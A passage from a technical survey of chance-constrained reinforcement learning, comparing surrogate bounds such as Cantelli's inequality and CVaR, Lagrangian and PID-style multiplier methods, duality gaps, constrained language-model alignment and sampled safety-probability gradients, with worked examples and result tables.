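In words, the average cost must lie a certain number of standard deviations below the budget. If the planner knew that the cost was normally distributed, a much smaller number would do:

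| Risk limit δ | Standard deviations, Cantelli | Standard deviations, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 0.02 | 7.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 31.61 | 3.09 |

The difference arises because Cantelli's bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. This difference grows steeply as the risk limit falls. No tighter bound that uses only the average and the variance holds for all distributions, because Cantelli's is exact when the cost is d with probability δ and a single lower value otherwise.

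However, Cantelli's surrogate is sometimes harder to satisfy than Markov's. For example, with a budget of 2 and a risk limit of 0.05, a policy might cost 0 on 99% of runs and 9 on the rest. Its average cost is 0.09, which satisfies Markov's surrogate. But its standard deviation is about 0.9, so Cantelli's sum is 3.99, which exceeds the budget.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, a term from finance, is the smallest number η such that the cost exceeds η with probability at most δ. A chance constraint requires the value-at-risk to be at most d. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst δ share of runs. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 equally likely runs, CVaR is the average cost of the 50 highest-cost runs.

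The lowest-cost run among those 50 has a cost no higher than their average. If the average is within the budget, so are that run and the 950 runs outside the worst 50. At most 5% of runs can then exceed the budget, so CVaR ≤ d implies the chance constraint. The bound is exact when the worst 50 runs all have the same cost, and it becomes looser as the tail gets longer.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids sorting the runs:

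CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/δ }

The minimum occurs at the value-at-risk. Any other ν gives an upper bound on the CVaR, and ν = 0 gives E[C]/δ, so a policy that passes Markov's test also passes the CVaR test. A policy that passes Cantelli's test does too, because μ + √((1 − δ)/δ) σ is the largest CVaR that any distribution with mean μ and variance σ² can have. CVaR is therefore the least conservative of the three.

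The overheating machine from the previous section, which may overheat more than once on at most 5% of runs, shows what this means for reward. Since overheatings come in whole numbers, a budget of 1 and a budget just under 2 allow exactly the same runs, but the surrogates treat them differently. The table gives the best average reward under each constraint when the policy may toss coins:

| Constraint | Budget of 1 | Budget just under 2 |
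|---|---|---|
| Markov | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Cantelli | 3.50 | 5.14 |
| CVaR | 7.88 | 8.38 |
| Chance constraint itself | 8.46 | 8.46 |

Running slowly all the time earns 3, so running fast adds almost nothing under Markov's surrogate. With a budget of 1, CVaR rules out a second overheating, and the best policy runs fast until the first one. Raising the budget towards 2 recovers most of the remaining lost reward without reducing safety.

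A designer may also want a CVaR constraint for its own sake. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) considers value-at-risk most useful when failure is well defined, such as a collision. In finance the size of a loss matters too, and CVaR takes it into account. Policy C in the first section, which costs 100 on 4% of runs, satisfies the chance constraint but has a CVaR of 80, far above its budget of 2. If those runs cost a million, the CVaR would be 800,000. A CVaR constraint therefore gives the agent a reason to limit the cost even of a run that has already exceeded the budget.

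Chow and colleagues compared the CVaR and chance constraints on a problem in which a buyer decides each period whether to accept a fluctuating price or wait. They set a limit of 3 on the total cost, at a risk limit of 0.05, and tested each learned policy on 10,000 simulated runs. With a policy gradient method, the choice of constraint made almost no difference. The average cost was 1.997 under CVaR and 1.994 under the chance constraint, and the value-at-risk was 2.000 under both. Without any constraint, the average cost was 1.177 and the value-at-risk was 4.005.

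With a second method, which also learned to predict future costs, the CVaR policy had the lower average cost (1.343 against 1.817). The best policy under the looser constraint cannot have a higher average cost than the best policy under the stricter CVaR constraint, so training must have missed the optimum by more than the difference between the two optimal average costs. Chow and colleagues blame local optima for the CVaR policies staying well below the limit of 3.

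### A learning algorithm built on Cantelli's bound

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compared these surrogates more thoroughly, using 30 training runs for each method and task. Its algorithm, Canary, imposes Cantelli's bound. Canary extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which uses trajectories from the current policy to predict how changing the policy would affect reward and average cost. At each step, CPO considers only policies close to the current one, where these predictions are most reliable.

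Canary also needs to predict the variance of the cost, and so the average of C². This is not a sum of costs that depend only on the current state and action, but it becomes one if the state includes yₜ, the cost accumulated before step t. Without discounting,

C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ)

For example, costs of 1 and then 2 contribute 1 and 4 + 4 = 8, which add up to 3² = 9. Each update then maximises the predicted reward, subject to Cantelli's bound and an average cost of at most d. If no nearby policy has an average cost of at most d, the update lowers the average cost without considering reward. If nearby policies can meet that limit but not Cantelli's bound, the update lowers the left-hand side of the bound as far as possible.

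Tangri and Calliess prove an upper bound on how far one update can overshoot the constraints. The bound goes to infinity as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. They used a discount factor of 1 in their experiments, so the bound provides no useful guarantee in that setting.

Tangri and Calliess favor Cantelli's bound mainly because it can be estimated with less noise when the risk limit is small. Suppose a learner has 1,000 trajectories and a risk limit of 0.02. An estimate of CVaR depends on the worst 20 or so, and a direct estimate of the violation probability depends on the trajectories that exceed the budget, which may be fewer still. Cantelli's bound uses the average and variance of the cost, which depend on every trajectory with a nonzero cost. Under several technical assumptions, they show that the relative noise in Cantelli's constraint stays bounded as the risk limit shrinks,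 while the relative noise in the other two constraints grows. This advantage shrinks as fewer trajectories have a nonzero cost, and it disappears once the share that do is no larger than the risk limit.

They tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a risk limit of 0.02. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and pays 1 for each visit to an icy tile. Two of the four baselines constrain CVaR: CVaR-CPO takes CPO's small steps, and CPPO uses a Lagrange multiplier. A version of CPO constrains the violation probability directly, and PPO, a standard algorithm, ignores safety. Each cell gives the average violation probability over the second half of training, the share of the 30 training runs that kept it within the limit, and the average return:

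| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task, but the abstract's claim that only Canary "reliably satisfies" the constraint everywhere is too strong. In PointGoal, 4 of Canary's 30 training runs exceeded the limit, and another 4 did so in IcyLake. CVaR-CPO was within the limit just as often in PointGoal and had a higher average return, but its return varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

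Canary's safety reduced its return. In IcyLake, its return was 28% lower than that of CVaR-CPO, whose average violation probability was at the limit. In EcoAnt, its return was 60% lower than that of CPO, which exceeded the limit by one percentage point. No method in EcoAnt finished just under the 2% limit, so the return of a policy that uses the whole risk limit is unknown. In a separate test on IcyLake with a range of risk limits, Canary's violation probability settled at a quarter to a half of the limit.

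Canary's policies in EcoAnt and PointGoal never satisfied Cantelli's bound. At δ = 0.02, the bound requires the average cost to be at least 7 standard deviations below the budget, but the median distance was 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The policies were still mostly safe because the bound is so loose. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 training runs kept the average cost further below the budget than the bound requires, so the optimiser added to the conservatism.

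Assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse. At the same distances, it predicts violation probabilities of around one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The actual probabilities were about two million times higher for EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher for PointGoal. A designer who replaced Cantelli's factor of 7 with the normal distribution's 2.05 would have had no guarantee on these tasks.

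### When the conservatism is worth it

Surrogates let a learner use well-tested CMDP algorithms, and their errors are conservative. This conservatism matters more in learning than in planning, because a learner works with noisy estimates and an imprecise optimiser can miss its target. CPO targeted the chance constraint directly and ended above the limit on all three tasks. Canary missed its stricter target on two of them but still usually met the chance constraint.

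The amount of slack depends on how long failures last, how much costs vary between runs and how long the tail is. The designer does not set these directly, and they all change with the policy during training. The same surrogate can therefore be nearly exact on one task and ten times too strict on another. A designer who knows something about the costs can reduce the slack by choosing a suitable bound. Boole's suits brief, isolated failures, Cantelli's suits costs that vary little from run to run, and CVaR suits problems with enough trajectories to estimate the tail.

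A surrogate can also rule out every policy. Suppose an accident costing 1,000 happens on 1% of runs whatever the agent does, and the budget is 2 with a risk limit of 0.05. The accidents use up only a fifth of the violations that the chance constraint permits. But they alone bring the average cost to 10 and the CVaR to at least 200, so no policy can satisfy the Markov, Cantelli or CVaR surrogate. Canary would then keep trying to reduce the cost, without regard to reward, even though the agent could have met the chance constraint from the start.

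## Penalty and Lagrangian methods

A surrogate constraint gives a guarantee by demanding more safety than the designer asked for. Penalty and Lagrangian methods can aim at the required safety directly. The learner runs the current policy many times, estimates its safe probability p_s, and adjusts the policy's parameters θ with a step that takes both reward and safety into account:

θ ← θ + α(∇J + λ∇p_s)

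Here ∇J is the direction that raises the average return fastest, ∇p_s is the direction that raises the safe probability fastest, and α is the step size. The weight λ determines how much safety counts when the two directions conflict. If λ is too small, the policy violates the constraint, and if it is too large, the policy is too conservative. The right value depends on how much return the policy loses for a small gain in safety, which is unknown before training. The methods below differ mainly in how they set λ.

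### A penalty stops short of the target

The quadratic penalty method maximises

J(π) − ½K((1 − δ − p_s)⁺)²

where (z)⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty therefore applies only while the policy is not safe enough, and K sets its strength. Taking the gradient gives the step above with λ = K(1 − δ − p_s)⁺, so the weight is proportional to the current shortfall in safety.

An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that the policy has a single parameter x, which is also its safe probability. The average return falls by 10x, and the constraint requires x ≥ 0.9. The best policy is clearly x = 0.9. Under the penalty method, reward pulls x down with a force of 10 and the penalty pushes it up with a force of K(0.9 − x). The two balance at

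x = 0.9 − 10/K

With K = 100 the policy settles at 0.80, and with K = 1,000 at 0.89. No finite K brings it to 0.9, because at that point the penalty vanishes and no longer offsets the reward's incentive to go lower. The designer could compensate by raising the target by 10/K, but would need to know the value 10 to do so.

A very large K instead makes the policy oscillate. With K = 3,000 and a step size of 0.001, a policy at x = 0.89 jumps to 0.91, where the penalty is zero. The reward then pulls it back to 0.90 and then 0.89, and the cycle repeats.

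### A multiplier can circle the solution

The Lagrangian method starts from

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(p_s − (1 − δ))

and looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimises it. It alternates between two updates:

λ ← (λ + K_I(1 − δ − p_s))⁺

θ ← θ + α(∇J + λ∇p_s)

The multiplier rises while the policy is less safe than required and falls while it is safer than required. In the example, x and λ both stop changing only at x = 0.9 and λ = 10, which is the solution.

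But the updates may never reach that point. The table starts at x = 0.89 and λ = 10, with α = 0.001 and K_I = 1,000. The last two columns add 500 × (0.9 − x) to the weight, a second term that depends only on the current shortfall.

| Update | x, multiplier only | λ, multiplier only | x, with added term | λ, with added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | 10 | 0.890 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 20 | 0.905 | 25.0 |
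| 2 | 0.910 | 20 | 0.908 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 10 | 0.901 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.897 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0 | 0.898 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 10 | 0.900 | 12.7 |

With the multiplier alone, the policy returns to its starting point after six updates and repeats this cycle forever, because λ lags behind x. After the first update, x is already at 0.9, but λ is still 20 because of the earlier shortfall, so x keeps rising. With the added term, the swings shrink by about 29% per update and die out.

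### Training as feedback control

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) explains both failures in terms of feedback control. A feedback controller adjusts an input to keep an output at a chosen level, as a thermostat adjusts a heater to keep a room at 20 °C. In training, the output is the safe probability, the chosen level is 1 − δ, and the input is the weight λ.

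The penalty method is then a proportional controller, which responds to the current error. A heater whose power is proportional to the temperature shortfall leaves the room slightly below its 20 °C target, because at the target it would give no heat. The multiplier is an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors. It removes the permanent shortfall but reacts late. Peng and colleagues combine the two, as in the last columns of the table.

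The reading of the multiplier as integral control comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, who worked with expected-cost constraints. In one simulated robot task, they found that the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. Building on an analysis by Platt and Barr from 1988, they describe training in continuous time as an oscillator:

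θ″ + Aθ′ + K_I g(θ)∇g(θ) = 0

The constraint violation g acts like the force of a spring, and A is the damping, which comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the example both are linear, so A is zero and the oscillations never stop. Real problems often have some curvature, so their oscillations may fade on their own. A proportional term adds a multiple of ∇g∇gᵀ, which is never negative, to the damping. Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which responds to changes in the violation and lets the controller act ahead of time. They warn that this term may be unstable, and Peng and colleagues leave it out.

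### Overshoot and integral separation

Under a chance constraint, the integral can grow much faster than it can shrink, a problem that expected-cost constraints need not have. A policy's probability of staying safe can fall short of the target 1 − δ by almost 1, but it can exceed the target by at most δ. With a target of 0.999, the integral can therefore shrink by at most 0.001 per iteration, however safe the policy has become.

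Suppose the target is 0.999 and the policy is safe on only 40% of runs for the first ten iterations. The integral grows by 10 × (0.999 − 0.4) = 5.99. Perfectly safe behaviour reduces it by only 0.001 per iteration, so removing this growth takes 5,990 iterations. At a target of 0.9, the same start adds 5 to the integral, and perfectly safe behaviour can remove it in 50 iterations. Until the growth is removed, λ is too large and the policy is conservative.

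The same asymmetry appears when the learner updates the multiplier after every run, as in Chen and colleagues' method. A safe run lowers the multiplier by an amount proportional to δ, and an unsafe run raises it by an amount proportional to 1 − δ, so at δ = 0.001 a single unsafe run cancels 999 safe ones.

To limit the overshoot, Peng and colleagues borrow a technique from control engineering called integral separation, which slows or stops the integral while the shortfall is large. Each iteration of their full algorithm, the separated proportional-integral Lagrangian (SPIL), has four steps:

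1. Estimate p_s as the share of safe trajectories and compute the shortfall, Δ ← 1 − δ − p_s.
2. Update the integral, I ← (I + K_S Δ)⁺.
3. Compute the weight, λ ← (K_P Δ + K_I I)⁺.
4. Update the policy, θ ← θ + (α/(1 + λ))(∇J + λ∇p_s).

In their simulation, K_S is 0 if Δ is above 0.2, 0.3 if Δ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and 1 otherwise. Ten iterations at 40% safety would then add nothing to the integral. Unlike the penalty, the proportional term K_P Δ turns negative when the policy is safer than required, so λ starts to fall at once. Dividing by 1 + λ turns the policy step into a weighted average of the two gradients, which keeps its size steady when λ is large. (For ∇p_s the algorithm uses the gradient of a smoothed version of the probability, which belongs with the model-based methods.)

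Integral separation reduces overshoot but does not rule it out. With these settings, the integral can still grow by 0.06 in one iteration, which takes at least 60 iterations to undo at a target of 0.999. The technique also needs a strong enough proportional term. In the example, K_P = 15 alone would leave x at about 0.23. The shortfall of 0.67 is above 0.2, so the integral would never switch on and the policy would stay unsafe. K_P would have to be above 50 to avoid this.

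### Car-following and robot tests

Peng and colleagues tested SPIL on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car, whose speed varies at random. The gap had to stay above 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, with probability at least 0.9 in one test and 0.999 in the other. Each iteration used 4,096 simulated trajectories, so the stricter target allowed about four unsafe ones. All methods used the same model-based gradients, and each result covers five training runs.

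| Method | Settings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | K_P = 12 | missed both targets, with more reward than SPIL |
| Penalty | K_P = 80 | missed both targets and oscillated |
| Lagrangian | K_I = 18 | roughly met both targets, but oscillated at 0.9 |
| SPIL | K_P = 15, K_I = 0.6 | met both targets without periodic oscillation |

SPIL also earned the most reward of the methods that met the targets. The Lagrangian method needed an integral coefficient 30 times larger than SPIL's. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier account of SPIL, reports that the Lagrangian method gave "terrible results" with K_I = 0.6.

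At the 0.9 target, SPIL reached a safe probability of 90.0 ± 1.8% and a reward of 23.01 ± 0.96. Peng and colleagues then varied its coefficients, testing 13 settings in all. The average safe probability ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, and the reward from 21.25 to 23.01. They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to its settings. This seems fair, since K_P and K_I each varied by a factor of 16 and the lowest reward was 7.6% below the highest.

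In the same figures, the average safe probability was slightly below 90% in 6 of the 13 settings. This is expected when a controller aims exactly at the limit, so a designer who needs the limit to hold must aim higher. The main comparison also used the setting with the highest reward, and the next best earned only 22.27. With five runs per setting, part of SPIL's lead may be luck.

The test of integral separation used five random seeds, chosen because their initial policies were less than 50% safe, and trained towards the 0.999 target. Without separation, the integral rose sharply, and the policy became completely safe but then earned little reward for a long time. With separation, the policy met the target and earned more reward. The benefit would be smaller from an ordinary initial policy, because these were chosen to be bad.

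Peng and colleagues also trained a policy for a wheeled robot that had to follow a straight path at 0.3 metres per second while another robot got in its way. The constraint required the centres of the two robots to stay more than 0.9 metres apart for 25 steps of 0.4 seconds, with probability at least 0.99. They modelled each robot as a circle with a radius of 0.4 metres, so the circles had to stay more than 10 centimetres apart.

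Peng and colleagues trained one network in simulation and ran it on the real robot in five scenarios. The robot drove around a slow obstacle and stopped to let a faster one pass. In the two hardest scenarios, they steered the obstacle towards the robot or blocked its way back to the path, and the robot still avoided it. This shows that the policy works outside the simulation, but not that it meets the 99% requirement. A policy with a violation probability of 10%, ten times the limit, would get through five runs without a violation 59% of the time. The requirement also applied to the simulated model, whose random disturbances they had set from experience rather than measurements. The test also provides little evidence about the integral term, because K_I was 0.02 and K_P was 60.

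### When duality justifies a multiplier

Even if the multiplier converges, it leads to the best safe policy only under certain conditions. Let d(λ) be the maximum of J + λ(p_s − (1 − δ)) over the available policies. A policy that meets the constraint has p_s ≥ 1 − δ, so d(λ) is at least P*, the best return under the constraint. The multiplier updates search for the λ that minimizes d(λ). If the minimum, D*, equals P*, strong duality holds. Otherwise there is a duality gap, D* − P*.

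Suppose that a learner can choose among three policies and needs a safe probability of at least 0.9:

| Policy | Safe probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 10 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 6 |
| Slow | 1.0 | 5 |

Medium is the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but no value of λ makes it maximize the Lagrangian. Below λ = 25 the Lagrangian is largest for Fast, and above 25 it is largest for Slow. At λ = 25 it equals 7.5 for both, so the duality gap is 1.5. A Lagrangian method would alternate between Fast, which is unsafe, and Slow, which is too cautious. If the learner may toss a coin before each run to choose between Fast and Slow, its expected return is 7.5, it is safe with probability 0.9, and the gap disappears. Whether strong duality holds therefore depends on which policies are available.

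For expected-cost constraints, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that strong duality holds over the set of all policies, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. Their proof relies on visit frequencies, which also make the linear program for CMDPs possible. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their visit frequencies, so it has the same expected return and costs as choosing between the two with a fair coin.

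This argument fails for chance constraints because visit frequencies do not determine the violation probability, as the example with working and resting showed. Adding a safety flag to the state makes the argument valid for joint chance constraints, but only if the policy can use the flag.

Without such a flag, weaker results are available. Chen and colleagues proved that the duality gap of a joint chance constraint is at most λ̂δT/(T + 1), which is also their bound on the reward lost to the step-count surrogate. This bound does not establish strong duality (a zero gap), but *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves it for a chance-constrained control problem, under certain assumptions about the dynamics and the cost function. Strong duality can also fail for expected-cost constraints, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain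 Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) develops a method for uncertain models that does not rely on it.

Restricting the policy class can also create a duality gap. Paternain and colleagues show that for expected-cost constraints this gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the error in approximating an arbitrary policy with one from the class. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. In their experiments on a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap grew as the policy became coarser, and the coarsest policy never learned the task.

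Even a large neural network can leave ε large because, as Paternain and colleagues point out, the network in most methods outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a policy cannot pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time without sometimes driving straight at it. Peng and colleagues use a deterministic network that takes only the current state as input, so the zero-gap theorem does not cover SPIL, and the evidence for SPIL comes from their experiments.

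### Convergence of the final policy

Strong duality guarantees that a good multiplier exists, but it does not guarantee that training ends with a good policy. Many guarantees apply to averages over training. For example, Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm's average return over all iterations is close to P* and that its average probability of being safe is at least 1 − δ. A learner that alternates between Fast and Slow meets both conditions, even though half of its policies are only 80% safe. The proof also assumes that the learner almost fully optimises the policy before each multiplier update, but in their experiments it took a single policy step.

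Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this problem for expected-value constraints in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. They note that the usual guarantee for methods that update the policy and the multiplier together applies to a mixture of all the policies from training. Using the mixture means storing every policy and picking one at random, and the one picked may violate the constraints badly. The final policy, which is what people use in practice, tends to oscillate.

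To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness (entropy) to the objective, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy. In the opening example, let x be the probability of choosing the safer of the two actions. Without the bonus, every x is equally good at λ = 10, and at any other multiplier the best x is 0 or 1. With a bonus of weight τ, the best x changes smoothly with the multiplier and equals 0.9 at λ = 10 + 2.2τ. The bonus also gives the objective curvature, which damps the oscillator of Stooke and colleagues. Lu and colleagues also shrink the multipliers slightly at each update.

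The guarantees give the number of policy gradient evaluations needed for the final policy to come within an error ε of the optimum, in problems with finitely many states and actions. If the learner finds the best policy almost exactly before each multiplier update, this number grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With one policy step per update, it grows as 1/ε^3.5, provided that the learner starts from a good initial policy. Halving the error then takes about 11 times as many evaluations, compared with 4 times as many in the first case. With K policy steps per update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ᴷ, so three steps reduce it to about 2.4. An earlier guarantee by Müller and colleagues, for finite horizons, has an exponent of 10.

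These results allow several constraints and, unlike many earlier ones, do not require every state to be a possible starting state. But like the duality theorem, they cover a chance constraint only if the designer first turns it into an expected cost, for example by adding a flag or a remaining budget to the state.

### Language models with constraints on averages

Researchers also use Lagrange multipliers to train language models for several goals at once. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) maximises the average helpfulness of a model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, while requiring the average safety score to exceed the original model's by at least b. This constrains the expected safety score, not the probability of an unsafe response.

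If the model could produce any distribution of responses, strong duality would hold and a formula would give the best distribution for each multiplier. An existing "one-shot" method uses this formula to compute the multiplier once, then trains the model with it. Because a real network cannot represent every distribution, Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the model and adjusting the multiplier according to the safety scores of the model's actual responses. They prove that, under several assumptions, the resulting model's reward and constraint values differ from the optimum by an amount of order √ν, where ν measures how far the network is from being able to represent every distribution.

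The comparison of the two methods used a model with 7 billion parameters and set the target safety improvement, b, to values from 3 to 9. Before each multiplier update, 64 responses were sampled for each of 600 prompts. The method with repeated corrections came closer to b at every level, while the one-shot method tended to fall short at low values and overshoot at high ones. Models trained with repeated corrections were also more helpful at the same level of safety.

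In a second experiment, training maximised a model's helpfulness while requiring it to become more harmless and funnier. Across 14 pairs of thresholds, the results were generally close to the required values. Helpfulness improved by 1.11 when both thresholds were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1. The experiment used only two constraints, and Zhang and colleagues call for tests with larger models and more complex constraints.

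At b = 5, the trained model gave fewer responses with safety scores below −20, but the constraint did not require this, since a model could also reach the threshold by making safe responses even safer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also constrains an expected cost, and its analysis bounds totals over all training iterations.

A chance constraint on single responses, though, would fit the framework of Zhang and colleagues. The designer could give a response a utility of 1 if its safety score is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise, so the average utility would be the probability of a safe response. No flag is needed because each run has only one step. The difficulty returns in longer conversations, where one unsafe response makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

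## Model-free learning from sampled trajectories

Every Lagrangian step in the previous section uses ∇p_s, the direction in which the safe probability rises fastest. A model-free learner has to estimate this gradient from trajectories alone. It can do so because the probability of each trajectory changes smoothly with the policy's parameters θ, even though the outcome, safe or unsafe, provides no gradient itself.

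### The gradient of the safe probability

Let G(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ is safe throughout and 0 otherwise. The safe probability is the total probability of the safe trajectories:

p_s(θ) = Σ_τ G(τ) Pr(τ; θ)

Only Pr(τ; θ) depends on θ. Since ∇f = f ∇log f for any positive function f,

∇p_s = Σ_τ G(τ) Pr(τ; θ) ∇log Pr(τ; θ) = E[ G ∇log Pr(τ; θ) ]

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its initial state, its actions and its transitions. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

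log Pr(τ; θ) = log μ(s₀) + Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The terms for the initial state and the transitions do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. This leaves the policy gradient formula from the first section, without a baseline:

∇p_s = E[ G Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Statisticians call ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) the score of the action. The learner can compute it from its own policy, and the transition probabilities affect only which trajectories occur.

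Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) proved this formula for joint chance constraints in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and believed it was the first explicit expression for such a gradient. However, Chow and colleagues had already derived an unbiased sampled gradient for chance constraints on total cost, which include the joint constraint as a special case.

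### Why the estimate is noisy

A single trajectory gives the estimate G × S, where S is the sum of its scores. Every action in a safe run gets the same credit, including one that almost caused a collision. The variance of S is the sum of the variances of the individual scores, so longer runs give noisier estimates.

The noise is worst when the policy is already quite safe. S averages zero over all trajectories, so when nearly every trajectory is safe and G is nearly always 1, the estimate is almost pure noise. Subtracting a baseline of 1 helps because (G − 1) × S has the same average but is 0 on safe trajectories and −S on unsafe ones. Only unsafe trajectories then change the policy, by making the actions taken in them less likely.

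Even so, the learner needs many trajectories when failures are rare. Suppose the violation probability v falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while the typical size of S and its average on failed runs stay the same. Estimating the gradient with the same relative accuracy then takes about 100 times as many trajectories with the baseline, and more than 10,000 times as many without it.

### The cost of rare events

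The learner also has to estimate the violation probability itself in order to adjust the multiplier. With M trajectories, the share of unsafe ones has a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/M). For the estimate to be within 10% of v at 95% confidence, 1.96 standard errors must be at most 0.1v, so

M ≥ 384 (1 − v)/v

This gives the following illustrative numbers:

| Violation probability | Trajectories needed | Expected violations among them |
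|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 3,500 | 346 |
| 0.05 | about 7,300 | 365 |
| 0.01 | about 38,000 | 380 |
| 0.001 | about 384,000 | 384 |

The learner needs to see roughly 350 to 380 violations, however rare they are. In a simulator this takes computing time, but on a real robot every violation might be a collision. The estimate also goes out of date whenever the policy changes. Peng and colleagues used batches of 4,096 trajectories, much smaller than the required sizes in the table. At a violation probability of 0.001, the standard error from such a batch is about half the probability being estimated.

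Methods from 2026 modify this approach but do not make it obsolete. Mestres and colleagues' formula still includes the sampled gradient. Canary avoids counting violations, but Tangri and Calliess did not compare it with the designs described below, so their results do not show whether Canary should replace those designs.

### Predicting the rest of the run

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing part of the outcome with a prediction. Let q(sₜ, aₜ) be the probability that the run stays safe from step t + 1 to the end, and let fₜ be the safety flag from exact planning, which is 1 until the first unsafe state and 0 from then on. The gradient is then

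∇p_s = E[ Σₜ fₜ q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

A run that fails at step 50 now provides information about its earlier actions, whereas G would be 0 for the whole run. A learned estimate of q is called a critic, and actor-critic methods train a policy together with a critic. Chen and colleagues prove that the variance falls for a simplified sum that leaves out the scores, but they describe the claim for the full estimate as an intuition. An inaccurate critic can bias the gradient.

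They tested both versions on the navigation task with five obstacles from the section on surrogate constraints, with a required safe probability of 0.95. Each training run made 250,000 updates, using one trajectory per update. In both versions, the average safety over training approached 95%, and the version with a critic got there faster and varied less between its five training runs. However, this critic was an S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. It therefore required the obstacles' locations, and it ignored the action and the time remaining.

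The average multiplier settled at about 20 without the critic and about 10 with it. If both versions estimated the same gradient without bias, their multipliers should be similar, so the critic may have made the safety gradient too large. A constant overestimate does little harm because the multiplier compensates for it.

A harder test was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft had to land while keeping its speed below 0.9 at every step, for up to 1,000 steps. The required safe probability was again 0.95. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 landings.

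| Method | Share of safe landings |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Constraint on average number of safe steps | 89.0% |
| Chance constraint, sampled gradient | 93.3% |
| Chance constraint, with critic | 95.3% |

Only the version with a critic met the requirement on average, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policy. The sampled gradient without a critic had about the same return as the method that constrained the number of safe steps. But this is not a fair comparison with the surrogate from Boole's inequality. Any policy that satisfied the surrogate would have been safe on at least 95% of landings, so the policies with 89.0% safety must have violated the surrogate's limit or been trained with a looser one.

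The last comparison used two robot tasks from Safety Gym. The baselines were DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and a version of DDPG with a Lagrange multiplier for average cost. The table gives averages and standard deviations for ten training runs:

| Method | PointGoal return | PointGoal safety | CarGoal return | CarGoal safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 14.8 ± 5.2 | 80.6 ± 14.0% | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 79.9 ± 39.9% |
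| DDPG with multiplier | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 89.4 ± 14.4% | 7.9 ± 7.4 | 89.4 ± 29.8% |
| Chance constraint, with critic | 6.8 ± 6.1 | 94.3 ± 5.3% | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 99.1 ± 2.0% |

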